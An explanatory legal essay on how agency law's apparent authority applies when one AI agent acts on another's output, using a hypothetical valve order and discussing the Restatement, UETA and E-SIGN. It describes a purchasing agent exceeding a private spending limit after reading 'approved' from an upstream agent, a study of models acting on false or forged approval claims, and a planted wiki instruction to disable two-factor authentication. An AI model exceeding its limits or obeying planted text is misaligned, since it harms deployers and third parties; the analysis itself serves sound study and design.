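# Apparent authority when one AI agent acts on another AI agent's output

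## What is apparent authority, and how does it arise between AI agents?

Apparent authority is a rule of agency law, the branch of law about people who act on behalf of others. It binds a person to a deal that someone else made in their name without permission, if the person's own words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that permission existed. The rule took shape in English and American law in the nineteenth century, and English lawyers also call it ostensible authority. It now matters for software because companies let AI agents place orders, quote prices and pass work to one another. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions without a person approving each one.

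The word "agent" has different meanings in computer science and law, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with both. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action it can expect to do best on its performance measure. In common law, an agent is a person who acts for another person and under that person's control, with the consent of both. Many programs meet Russell and Norvig's definition, but lawyers disagree about whether any program can meet the legal one.

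### Three parties, two kinds of authority

A restaurant owner hires a manager, Tom, and tells her wine merchant that Tom does the buying. She privately tells Tom to ask her before he spends more than $2,000. Tom orders $3,000 of Burgundy without asking. The owner is the principal, the person on whose behalf another acts, and Tom is her agent. The merchant is the third party, who deals with the principal through the agent.

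The standard American definitions are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to him that the principal wishes him to act that way. Tom knew about the $2,000 limit, so he had no actual authority for the Burgundy.

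Actual authority extends beyond the literal instruction. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send a document overnight for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The principal named no courier, so the agent may choose one, and paying UPS $95 when the post office charges $75 would probably be reasonable if the mail had been unreliable lately. Paying $150 would not be, and the agent would owe the principal the extra $50. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalty, which removes one of the law's usual means of keeping agents within bounds. In an example from the Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an instruction to repair a car's brakes implies permission to use a half-inch socket, but not to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

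Section 2.03 of the Restatement describes apparent authority as an actor's power to affect a principal's legal relations with third parties. The power exists when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations, meaning words or conduct that convey assent or intention to others. Under Section 3.03, the principal creates this power by manifesting that another has authority to act with legal consequences for the principal. The Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's.

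So the owner owes the merchant $3,000, and her complaint is against Tom. A private limit restricts what the agent may do, but it doesn't change what the outsider may believe. This matters for AI agents because their limits are usually in instructions that outsiders never see. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a customer service assistant whose developer has told it not to give free shipping. A customer chatting with that assistant can't read the instruction.

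Section 2.03 of the Restatement gives apparent authority to "an agent or other actor", so it can exist without an agency relationship. Under section 3.11, ending someone's actual authority does not by itself end their apparent authority. If the owner fires Tom on Monday and tells nobody, the merchant who fills his order on Tuesday can still hold her to it. A company is in the same position if it withdraws an AI agent's permission to buy but leaves the program connected to its suppliers.

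### The elements

The definition breaks into four parts, and a change to the restaurant story can knock out any one of them.

Apparent authority requires a manifestation by the principal. If Tom had printed his own business cards and the owner had never said or done anything to suggest to the merchant that Tom was her buyer, the merchant would have only Tom's word, which is not enough. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Under the same rule, an AI agent cannot create its own authority by claiming to have it. The company behind it must say or do something to suggest that authority, and it is contested whether switching the program on is enough when the company has done nothing else.

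The third party must also believe that the agent has authority. A merchant who had heard about the $2,000 limit could not claim to believe that Tom was free to spend $3,000. When software receives the order, it is already hard to say who holds any belief, because a program may accept the order before any person reads it.

The belief must be reasonable. An order of thirty cases of wine for a busy restaurant might not seem suspicious, but an order for a sports car on the restaurant's account should.

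The last requirement is that the manifestation caused the belief. Suppose the owner had vouched for Tom to her fishmonger, and the wine merchant never heard of it. She has made a manifestation and the merchant has a belief, but her manifestation did not cause it, so the merchant loses.

A business's sincere belief that someone had authority may not be enough to enforce what that person signed. In a case against the trampoline park Sky Zone, summarized by the New Jersey Courts, someone other than the parent signed the park's waiver, and the child then fractured a leg. The park sought to send the family's claim to arbitration under the waiver, arguing that it had reasonably believed in the signer's apparent authority. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court affirmed after reviewing the Restatement's text and commentary. It held that, on the record before it, the park was not entitled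 as a matter of law to enforce the waiver on that ground.

American sources differ on whether the third party must also have suffered a loss. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority doesn't require one, but the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction requires the third party to have relied on the principal's representation to its detriment. The Restatement puts that requirement in a related rule, estoppel (section 2.05), which covers a person who made no manifestation but who intentionally or carelessly caused the third party's belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A seller that has accepted an order but not yet packed it is therefore in a better position under the Restatement than under the jury instruction.

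### The valve order

A manufacturer needs 500 valves. It subscribes to a forecasting service from an outside provider, a company that supplies a model or an AI agent to others. The provider's forecasting agent sends the manufacturer's purchasing agent the message "approved: order 5,000 valves". The manufacturer has privately limited its purchasing agent to $50,000 an order, but the agent orders 5,000 valves from a seller at $40 each, for $200,000. The manufacturer keeps the 500 it needs and resells the other 4,500 at $24, losing $16 on each, or $72,000 in total.

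The correct order would have cost $20,000, well within the limit. An order at the limit would have bought 1,250 valves, and the manufacturer would have lost $12,000 on the surplus. Enforcing the limit in the ordering software would therefore have prevented most of the damage.

Here, the forecasting agent is the upstream agent, which produces the output, and the purchasing agent is the downstream agent, which receives that output and acts on it. The manufacturer is the purchasing agent's deployer because it put the agent to use and the agent acts for its business.

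The manufacturer's dealings with the seller are almost the same as in the restaurant story. The manufacturer is in the owner's position and the seller is in the merchant's, with a private limit that the seller could not see. The link between the provider and the manufacturer is stranger. A forecasting company has no say over its customer's money, so its software cannot "approve" a purchase on the provider's own authority. The word makes sense only as a report that somebody at the manufacturer had approved the order, or perhaps that the forecast had passed one of the provider's checks. Only the manufacturer's own software took the word for approval.

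That makes it first a question of actual authority. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". If the manufacturer had configured its purchasing agent to take order quantities from the forecasting service, it could be said to have designated the provider for that purpose. It is much more doubtful that this would also have let the provider lift the $50,000 limit. If the seller wins against the manufacturer, the manufacturer may then claim against the provider, so the seller's win may not settle who finally bears the $72,000.

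### How a report turns into an instruction

A purchasing agent with a $50,000 limit might place a $200,000 order partly because of how language models take in text. The deployer's instructions, a user's request, a web page and another program's reply all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. Labels mark where each piece came from. In OpenAI's format, every message has a role, such as system, developer, user or tool, and the application that calls the model sets that role.

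The *Model Spec* uses these labels to rank the instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's root rules rank highest, followed by system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text rank last and have "no authority". The model should treat any instructions in them as information unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. OpenAI trains its models on conflicts between these sources so that they learn the ranking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, sets a similar rule for teams of agents. When a Claude model directs other copies of itself, they should treat its messages as instructions from an operator or user, but it should treat whatever they send back only as input.

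(Both companies use legal-sounding words for something else. "Authority" in the *Model Spec* means a claim on the model's obedience, with no bearing on who is party to a contract. Anthropic lists itself, its business customers and their users as Claude's "principals", whereas in agency law the purchasing agent's principal, if it has one, is the manufacturer.)

The labels help only if someone applies them well. Agents of different companies increasingly communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025. An A2A message consists of parts that can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The program that delegates a task, called the client, can see a public card describing the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's model, memory or plan. In Ghumare's sample code,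 the client labels its message with the role "user", even though a human may not have typed it, and the reply comes back as plain text. A few lines of code written by the receiving company's developer then determine whether that text enters the model's input as a tool result, which ranks lowest, or inside a user message, which ranks much higher.

So the purchasing agent receives text and has to infer what kind of statement it is. "Approved: order 5,000 valves" could be a command to buy, a report that someone with the power to approve the order has done so, or a quotation from a document the forecasting agent had read. Structured data doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a field marked "approved" with the value "true" doesn't show who approved what.

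The rule about treating outside text as information doesn't prevent this either, even when a model follows it perfectly. The purchasing agent can decline to take orders from the forecasting agent, but still accept as fact that approval has been given and buy the valves. Some trust of this kind is unavoidable. Under the *Model Spec*, a coding assistant should follow the setup notes in a project's files, because a user who asks for a new feature has implicitly delegated that much authority to them. Anthropic says Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool. Artzt and deVadoss warn in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that downstream agents may take an upstream fault as fact and turn it into an irreversible action before any human has reviewed the chain.

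Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured something close to this. In their example, a message reports that a $100 expense claim has been approved when it has not. They tested models on pairs of cases with the same visible message, where the only difference was whether the approval was real, and the models could not see that difference. In one study, adding an authenticated delegation to the message raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by a similar amount when it was true. The delegation made the model more willing to act but no better at telling real approvals from false ones. But in a later experiment, a verified identity did not change how often two models chose the protected action, and it cut the rate for a third, Nemotron, from 50% to zero.

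Zhu and colleagues also found that when the proof of authorization was invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but a check built into the tool blocked every request. In the valve example, the purchasing agent might not follow a $50,000 limit written into its instructions, while the same limit in the ordering software would have stopped the purchase. They also found that a false claim could pass such a check when its proof carried a valid signature from a compromised signer.

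### Four patterns

Who runs the agents on either side of a message decides which legal question, if any, the message raises.

1. One deployer runs both agents. A company's planning agent hands a task to the same company's purchasing agent and gets a result back. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for a feature that does this, describes a root agent that creates subagents, sends them messages and combines their answers. Every agent in the tree can use the tools the developer has connected, so a subagent can ask for an order to go out without the root agent repeating the request.

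2. The agents belong to two trading parties. The seller's sales agent offers valves at $36 when the seller has privately told it to go no lower than $40, and the buyer's agent accepts. This is the merchant's case with software in two of the three places. Anthropic's constitution anticipates it: a Claude model that negotiates against another person's AI agent need not follow that agent's instructions.

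3. An outside provider's agent advises the buyer's agent, which then deals with a seller. The valve order is of this kind. Srinivasan (2026) describes a harder version, in which a coordinating agent picks specialist agents from other companies while it is running, so that no human chose the combination. She adds that such handoffs are typically unlogged. Had the purchasing agent found the forecasting service by itself, the manufacturer would never have conveyed anything to anyone about that provider, and might have no record of the line that started the trouble.

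4. A stranger forges or plants the output. The *Model Spec* has the example of a company wiki page that an attacker has altered, so that an assistant whose user told it to follow the page finds instructions to switch off two-factor authentication. The A2A Project's *a2a-samples*, a collection of demonstration code, warns developers to handle everything from an outside agent as untrusted input, including the card on which it describes itself.

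Pattern 4 covers two situations that the law would probably treat differently. In the first, a stranger sends the seller an order in the manufacturer's name. The manufacturer has sent nothing, so the seller has no manifestation to rely on unless the manufacturer's carelessness contributed to the fraud. In the second, the stranger plants "approved: order 5,000 valves" in a file that the purchasing agent reads. The seller then receives a genuine message from the manufacturer's own system and cannot see that the approval behind it was forged.

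### When both agents belong to one company

In pattern 1, the valve mistake would begin with the manufacturer's own forecasting agent sending the purchasing agent the same wrong line. Apparent authority does not apply at this point, however convincing the word "approved" looks, because it is a power to affect the principal's relations with third parties. Both agents belong to the manufacturer, so there is no third party, and the manufacturer cannot be bound by a contract with itself.

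The message can still affact actual authority, which is what the manufacturer allowed its purchasing agent to do. The company's own configuration determines that authority, and good design keeps it stable as work moves down the tree. The *Model Spec*, for instance, requires an assistant that delegates work to make sure its subagents stay within the scope the user agreed to, including spending limits. One company here means one legal person, so if a sister company in the same corporate group runs the forecasting agent, that company is an outsider and the case falls under pattern 3.

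The purchasing agent then sends its order, and the seller becomes the first outsider to rely on anything. The seller sees only an order for 5,000 valves at $40. It cannot tell whether the forecast behind the order came from the manufacturer's own software or a provider's, and its claim against the manufacturer is the same either way. But if the forecast was made in-house, the manufacturer has no provider to seek the $72,000 from.

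## Can an AI agent be an agent in law?

In the valve order, the purchasing agent took the place of Tom, the restaurant manager. But Tom is a person, and under the prevailing American rule a computer program cannot be anyone's agent. This position, called the tool view, treats an order that a program sends as the user's own act. Since the 1990s, a number of scholars have argued for the agency view, which holds that courts should apply agency rules to software, directly or by analogy. The two views often lead to the same result, but the results can differ when a program exceeds its instructions, as the manufacturer's did.

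### The rule in the Restatement

Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a 2020 student note by Powell, explains that "person" covers individuals, governments and their bodies, organizations with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations, and any other entity with that capacity. Comment e, part of the section's official explanation, excludes software: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The notes to the section treat animals the same way. In one illustration, a dog that has learned to fetch beer from a liquor store on its owner's tab is only the owner's means of buying the beer.

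In *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006), DeMott, the Reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement, compares a program that makes deals to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. In her view, if the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's legal position is the same as if a fax machine had malfunctioned.

An employer is not liable for harm that an employee causes on a "frolic", an outing for the employee's own purposes. For example, a delivery driver who hits a cyclist while taking the company van to a friend's wedding might be on a frolic. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, so the manufacturer could not disown the valve order by claiming that its software had acted for its own purposes.

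A program cannot be an agent, even if it negotiates better than most adults, because it has no rights or obligations of its own. DeMott notes that the physical and mental ability required of an agent is minimal, so a minor can bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the minor.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds two weak points in comment e. The comment describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present", which suggests that better technology could change the rule. It also relies on a single article, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and omits earlier work that reached the opposite conclusion. Sommer described a programmed machine as simply responding to its programming and outside inputs, and Kolt considers such descriptions out of date.

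Under the Restatement's test, an entity can be an agent in law only if it can hold rights and owe duties, and a model doesn't meet that test just by becoming more capable. The law would have to change so that a program could, for example, own money that a seller could collect.

### The case for treating software as an agent

Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, worried about the people who use such programs. He imagined a factory program that tracks stock, invites bids and orders supplies while balancing priorities such as low storage costs and steady production. Sooner or later it would place an order that followed logically from its settings but nobody at the factory wanted. If every order counts as the factory's own act, the program has unlimited power to bind the factory. Kerr thought this was unjust and would discourage online trade.

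He proposed authority as the limit on which orders bind the user. An order that went beyond the user's consent would not be binding unless the user had made it look to outsiders as if the program had permission.

Agency requires consent from both sides, and a program can't consent. Kerr responded by separating two parts of agency law. The internal part covers the duties that principal and agent owe each other, and the external part covers the agent's power to change the principal's position toward third parties. A dispute over an online order involves only the principal and the third party. Kerr argued that for such a dispute, it is enough that the principal was willing to let the agent act. He quoted the English treatise *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency*, according to which an agent might not even need to know about the authority.

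Kerr admitted that this was not enough by itself. Agency law applies only to legal persons, so a legislature would first have to deem programs to be agents. On DeMott's reading, the American statutes on automated contracts treat programs as tools rather than agents.

Kerr found a precedent in Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but ran much of Rome's commerce and made contracts for their masters. A slave's contract always bound the other side, but it bound the master only if he had authorized it. Kerr warned that a cunning master could exploit this by sending a slave out without clear authority, then keeping the good bargains and disowning the bad ones. He found no evidence that this was common, but a company could do the same with software if its private settings determined which orders were binding on it.

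Later proponents of the agency view try to apply it without requiring consent or personhood. Kolt reports that Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in a 2011 book, and Lauren Scholz, in a 2017 article, suggested treating programs as "constructive agents", meaning that the law would treat them as agents although they don't meet the usual requirements. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt also quotes, points out that human agents use discretion and sometimes act against their instructions, so agency law already has rules for this.

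Kolt draws on Chopra and White for a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency rules to a program grows stronger as the program becomes more autonomous. A valve seller would find this hard to apply, because the seller can't see whether an order came from a simple stock-control script or a language model with wide discretion.

Powell goes further and argues that autonomous systems should be persons for the purposes of agency law. Unlike the beer-fetching dog, which follows a fixed routine, an autonomous system can handle surroundings that nobody specified in advance, so Powell concludes that such systems are ends in themselves and deserve legal recognition. The step from handling unforeseen surroundings to having moral worth is large, and Powell's evidence for it includes a start-up's plan for a virtual girlfriend. Legal recognition would also leave open how a program could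 pay damages.

Powell falls back on a device that the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) whose operating agreement commits it to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws as its only member. Where state law requires every LLC to have a member, the founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both. An LLC is a legal person, so it can be an agent under the Restatement. Powell concedes that legislatures could easily close this loophole.

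If the manufacturer had appointed such an LLC to buy its valves, the seller would have another company to sue, though that company would perhaps have no money. The purchasing agent in the valve order runs on the manufacturer's account and has no LLC, so Bayern's LLC arrangement doesn't change its status.

### Objections to the agency view

Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that if bots were agents with actual authority, the relationship with their users "would be unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". According to Kolt, one of his reasons was that bots follow their programming without exercising judgment. That reason is less convincing now, because an AI purchasing agent that takes the word "approved" to lift a spending limit has interpreted its instructions, even if badly.

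Despite his LLC device, Bayern thinks agency law "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms". The valve order supports him, because to rule on actual authority, a court would have to decide what the purchasing agent reasonably believed about the $50,000 limit. Under the tool view, it wouldn't need to. Kolt describes finding out what an AI agent "knows" as an open scientific question. Kerr could largely avoid the problem in 1999 because he assumed that programmed instructions would not be ambiguous, although he expected this to change. Deployers now instruct AI agents in ordinary English, which can be as ambiguous as a restaurant owner's instructions to her manager.

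In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues ask who an AI agent's principal would be. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and a user types a request. All of them steer what the AI agent does, and the user can't see or change most of it. Agency law assumes that an agent is under its principal's control, but here none of them is clearly the principal.

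An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, gives examples of how the roles can shift. A traveler who tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under $300 is at best a third party, even though the software is helping her. In another, a new author hires LitAI, a fictional literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch books to publishers. The author is a principal, but her agent is the company.

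The paper also considers whether LitAI's software could be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent must answer personally to the author and put her interests ahead of LitAI's. The software can't do the first because it has no assets, or the second because its developer's instructions override the author's. The paper therefore concludes that LitAI must be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

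This objection is strongest against the idea that an AI agent owes its user loyalty. It matters less to an outsider who wants to enforce an order, which is where Kerr's separation of the internal and external parts is useful. The valve seller doesn't need to know who trained the model. The order came from the manufacturer's system in the manufacturer's name, so the manufacturer is the obvious candidate for principal.

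The upstream message is much harder to attribute to any one company. The provider's forecasting agent produced the word "approved", perhaps using another company's model, and the manufacturer's configuration gave the word its effect. Each company could plausibly deny that the approval was its own statement.

Cheong and colleagues also doubt that courts could tell when software was on a frolic, because the usual signs, such as drunkenness or a personal motive, are human. They reject the comparison for that reason, whereas DeMott rejects it because software is an instrument.

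### Agency law as a source of ideas

Some scholars use agency law without asking courts to apply it to software. Kolt calls it an "analytic lens". In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the kinds of deals or the customers the agent may target. Human agents also receive incomplete instructions, and agency law sometimes requires them to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, which would make them more likely to ask.

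In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid. Engineers should prevent those harms with methods that suit software, such as restrictions in the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. A $50,000 cap in the manufacturer's ordering software would be one such method.

They criticize Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and leaving out the third parties whom agency law also protects. They also warn that equating software with human agents could lead to legal personhood for software, which companies could use to avoid liability.

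These are good reasons for the manufacturer to build a better purchasing system, but they don't help a judge decide who should pay for the valves already ordered.

### What the choice changes

Under the tool view, the manufacturer ordered the 5,000 valves. The $50,000 limit was a setting on its machine, and the seller doesn't need to prove that anyone had authority. The manufacturer can still use the ordinary defenses of contract law, including mistake. American courts generally let a party out of a contract for a one-sided mistake only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for 5,000 valves at $40 each might look normal to a seller, in which case the manufacturer would have to pay in full.

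Kerr doubted that a user could rely on mistake under a pure tool view. He reasoned that if the program's order is the user's own act, a court would not regard the user as mistaken. This seems too strict, because a buyer who types 5,000 instead of 500 has made a mistake even though the order is the buyer's own act. The difficulty is that nobody at the manufacturer had any belief about this particular order. A court would have to find the mistake in something more general, such as the manufacturer's belief that its system would order only what the factory needed.

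Under the agency view, the seller has to show that the purchasing agent had authority. The agent probably had no actual authority to spend more than $50,000, so the case depends on apparent authority. If the manufacturer had told the seller to accept orders from its system and had paid for several large ones, the seller could reasonably believe this order was authorized too, and the manufacturer would have to pay, as it would under the tool view.

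Suppose the manufacturer had told its suppliers that any order above $50,000 needed the purchasing director's signature. A seller who knew this could not reasonably rely on an unsigned order for $200,000, so the order would not bind the manufacturer under the agency view. It might not bind the manufacturer under the tool view either, because the missing signature would give the seller reason to suspect a mistake.

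The views differ most when the seller is a stranger. Suppose the purchasing agent finds a new seller online, and the manufacturer has communicated with that seller only through the agent. Under the tool view, the order is the manufacturer's own communication and can bind it. Under the agency view, the agent's own statements are not enough to establish apparent authority, so the seller loses unless a court accepts that deploying the agent was a manifestation by the manufacturer.

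The seller would also be worse off than if it had dealt with an unauthorized human. A person who makes a contract for a principal without authority is normally liable to the third party for the loss, but the seller could not recover its loss from a program, which has no assets.

Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues more generally that agency law stops being useful when AI systems are at their fastest, most autonomous and most opaque, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Deployers would therefore be better protected from liability the less they controlled their software.

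Kerr saw the advantage of the opposite rule, under which users bear the risk of what their programs do. Users are best able to control that risk, and bearing it gives them a strong incentive to program and monitor the software carefully. The manufacturer could have capped its orders, while a new seller had no way to discover the limit. The tool view is therefore the better starting point when a deployer's own software deals with an outsider, provided that the mistake defense remains available.

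### "Agent or other actor"

Section 2.03 of the Restatement may make it unnecessary to settle a program's legal status, since a program that cannot be an agent might still have apparent authority as an "other actor".

DeMott discusses a case that tested the section on someone with no formal position at the company being sued. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, which a federal court in Massachusetts decided in 2006, Albert Arillotta emailed CSX about buying old railcars for scrap. He had an email address at recoveryexpress.com because Recovery Express shared its office and email service with his business. CSX let him take the railcars apart and haul them away, but his check for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX then sued Recovery Express.

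The court asked whether Recovery Express, by giving Arillotta a company email address, had led CSX to reasonably believe that he could buy railcars for the company. It decided that an address alone was not enough, since otherwise every employee with company email, "down to the night watchman", could bind the company to the same contracts as its president. CSX lost because the address was too little evidence of what Arillotta was allowed to do. The court considered apparent authority even though he had no formal position.

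Arillotta was a human being, but Comment e says only that a program cannot be a principal or an agent, which leaves room for a program to be an "other actor". However, the third party must believe that the actor has authority, which DeMott explains as a belief in *actual* authority. If a program can never have actual authority, a seller who knows it is dealing with software would have to believe something legally impossible.

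A court could reply that business people don't think in these terms. The seller believes the manufacturer will honor its system's orders, and perhaps that should be enough. The argument is plausible, but *CSX* doesn't settle it.

Accepting this reading of "other actor" would not help the manufacturer avoid the valve order. Apparent authority is a reason to hold a principal to a deal, so the seller would gain a second ground for enforcing the order. The manufacturer could avoid the order for lack of authority only if the court also stopped treating it as the manufacturer's own act, and the phrase "other actor" does not require that.

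The phrase "other actor" is more useful when the software belongs to another company. Suppose the manufacturer gives the forecasting provider an email address at its domain, and the provider's program uses it to order 5,000 valves. Under the tool view, the order is the provider's act. As a company, the provider is a legal person, so it can be an "other actor" even if the manufacturer never made it an agent. The seller could then argue apparent authority without having to show that a program can hold it. But if the email address were the only evidence, the seller would probably lose, as CSX did.

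## What do the statutes say when one machine contracts with another?

By 2000, American statutes already allowed two programs to make a contract that no person had read, and those statutes largely follow the tool view. So if the manufacturer's purchasing agent orders 5,000 valves and the seller's system accepts, the manufacturer can't escape the contract by pointing out that no human agreed to it. Its two remaining arguments are that the order wasn't its own act, or that it was but a court should release it because of a mistake. The first is a dispute about attribution, the legal step that treats a system's output as the act of a particular person. The statutes address attribution fairly clearly but leave most of the law on mistake to older rules.

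### Contracts that no person reads

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it. The Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, so a seller that takes orders through an automated system would have trouble denying that it agreed.

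Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. The definition covers a web shop's checkout as well as an AI purchasing agent. The official comment calls such a program a tool with "no independent volition of its own". But the drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write their own instructions. They invited courts to read the definition accordingly if that happened, but didn't explain what should follow from the new reading. Supporters of the agency view can cite this passage, as they can the words "at present" in the Restatement's comment on software, but neither gives their argument much support.

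Under section 14(1), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, which is in force, has the same wording. A contract normally requires an intention to make the deal, and according to the official comment, that intention comes from programming and using the machine. The manufacturer therefore supplied the intention when it began using its purchasing agent.

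Proskauer points out that a tool's programmers and its users may want different things. A developer could build a shopping assistant that favors the developer's commercial partners when the user wants the lowest price. The comment doesn't explain whose intention would count. The answer seems easy in the valve order, because the manufacturer configured the purchasing agent and chose to use it, but it would be harder when the user is a consumer who can change almost nothing about the product.

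### Whose act was the order?

Under section 9(a), an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The comment extends this to the acts of the person's human and electronic agents, and gives three examples of purchase orders that the Act attributes to the person or company named. In the first, a person types their own name on an emailed order. In the second, an employee, "pursuant to authority", types the employer's name. In the third, a company's computer, programmed to order goods when it receives inventory information "within particular parameters", sends an order in the company's name.

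The computer in these examples does not need authority, although the employee does. Nothing in section 9(a) makes attribution depend on the user's settings. If it did, the seller would have to prove facts about a system it has never seen. The manufacturer might argue that the computer in the example stayed within its parameters, while its own purchasing agent went $150,000 over the limit, but this argument is weak because those parameters describe the information that triggers an order. A court could still consider authority for reasons outside the Act, because the comment leaves the existing law of attribution unchanged.

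By contrast, an order that a stranger sends in the manufacturer's name from some other computer is not the manufacturer's act. The seller can try to prove that an order is genuine by any means, including a security procedure such as a digital signature. According to the comment, the seller may need such a procedure to answer a claim that a hacker intervened. A valid signature could show that the valve order came from the manufacturer's system, but not that anybody at the manufacturer had approved it.

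Section 9(b) then makes the effect of attribution depend on the context, the parties' agreement and other law. If the manufacturer and the seller had agreed in writing that large orders needed the purchasing director's signature, an unsigned order for 5,000 valves would still be the manufacturer's act, but it might have no effect as an order.

### Who can undo an error?

Some commentators think the Act gives users a broad right to reverse what their AI agents do. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10(2) as allowing the customer to reverse the purchase if the assistant offered no way to prevent or correct the error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads it similarly and adds that the right exists "even if the user made the error".

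The wording is much narrower, because section 10(2) covers only a mistake that an individual makes while using "the electronic agent of another person". It protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 into a store's website, if the site has no confirmation page or other chance to fix the number. The official comment explicitly excludes an error that comes from the electronic agent. It calls this a "system error", to which other rules apply.

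The broader reading might work for a customer who mistypes the number while talking to another company's assistant. But the customer has to notify "the other person" who received the erroneous record, and return whatever was supplied. Those requirements fit a store that runs its own assistant, but they fit badly when one company provides the assistant and a different merchant shipped the mugs.

The manufacturer can't use section 10(2). The Act lists individuals separately from corporations, so a company is not an individual, and the error came from the manufacturer's own system. An individual also loses the right after benefiting from the goods, and the manufacturer kept 500 valves and resold the rest. If a human purchasing clerk mistypes a quantity on a seller's site, the employer may not be able to use the clerk's right, because section 14(2) mentions individuals acting "for another person"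 and section 10(2) doesn't.

Businesses can use section 10(1), which applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party may avoid the effect of an erroneous record if the other would have caught the error by following it too. Suppose the seller had agreed to send every order above 1,000 units back for confirmation, but its system skipped this step. The manufacturer would have a claim to avoid the order only if the confirmation would have exposed the mistake. If the request had gone to the same purchasing agent, which had already accepted the word "approved", the agent would probably have confirmed all 5,000 valves. To catch the error, the procedure would have to send the order to a person or an independent check.

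Another difficulty is that section 10 covers errors "in a transmission between parties", and the seller received exactly the order that the purchasing agent sent. The comment treats a buyer who types 1,000 but means 100 as covered, so the drafters seem to have understood "transmission" loosely. Even on that loose reading, the section may not cover a quantity that went wrong inside the buyer's system before the order existed.

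That leaves section 10(3), which refers the parties to their contract and other law, including the law of mistake. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10* does not expressly mention the law of mistake, though "other law" should be broad enough to include it. To get relief under that law, the mistaken party must not bear the risk of the mistake, a condition that is especially awkward for users of AI agents. Stern and Greenwood ask whether customers take on that risk simply by using software that is well known for misreading instructions. They also ask when the other side should have noticed the mistake. In their example, an assistant books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. If the assistant had left the hotel a note about the conference in Texas, the hotel might have had reason to know. The valve seller received no such clue, unless the size of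 the order was one.

### The federal act and the Virginia act

The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) also protects contracts that programs make. Under section 7001(h) (text hosted by Justia), a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents were involved, as long as each program's actions are "legally attributable" to the person who would be bound. The act contains no test for when actions are attributable. Section 7001(b) (U.S. Code, 2011) preserves other legal rights and duties, except requirements that a record be on paper or carry a handwritten signature.

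States that have adopted the uniform act can apply it in place of E-SIGN, so the gap matters most in New York. Proskauer notes that New York's statute has no express provision on electronic agents. A New York court might borrow from the uniform act and its comments. Otherwise it would have to find a basis for attribution in general contract or agency law, where the tool view and the agency view are still in dispute.

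Virginia also has a narrower statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which covers deals in software and digital information. It wouldn't apply to the valves, but it could apply if the manufacturer's purchasing agent bought another year of forecasts from the provider's sales agent. The act binds a person who uses an electronic agent to what that agent does. However, under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), a court "may grant appropriate relief" if the programs' operations resulted from fraud, electronic mistake "or the like".

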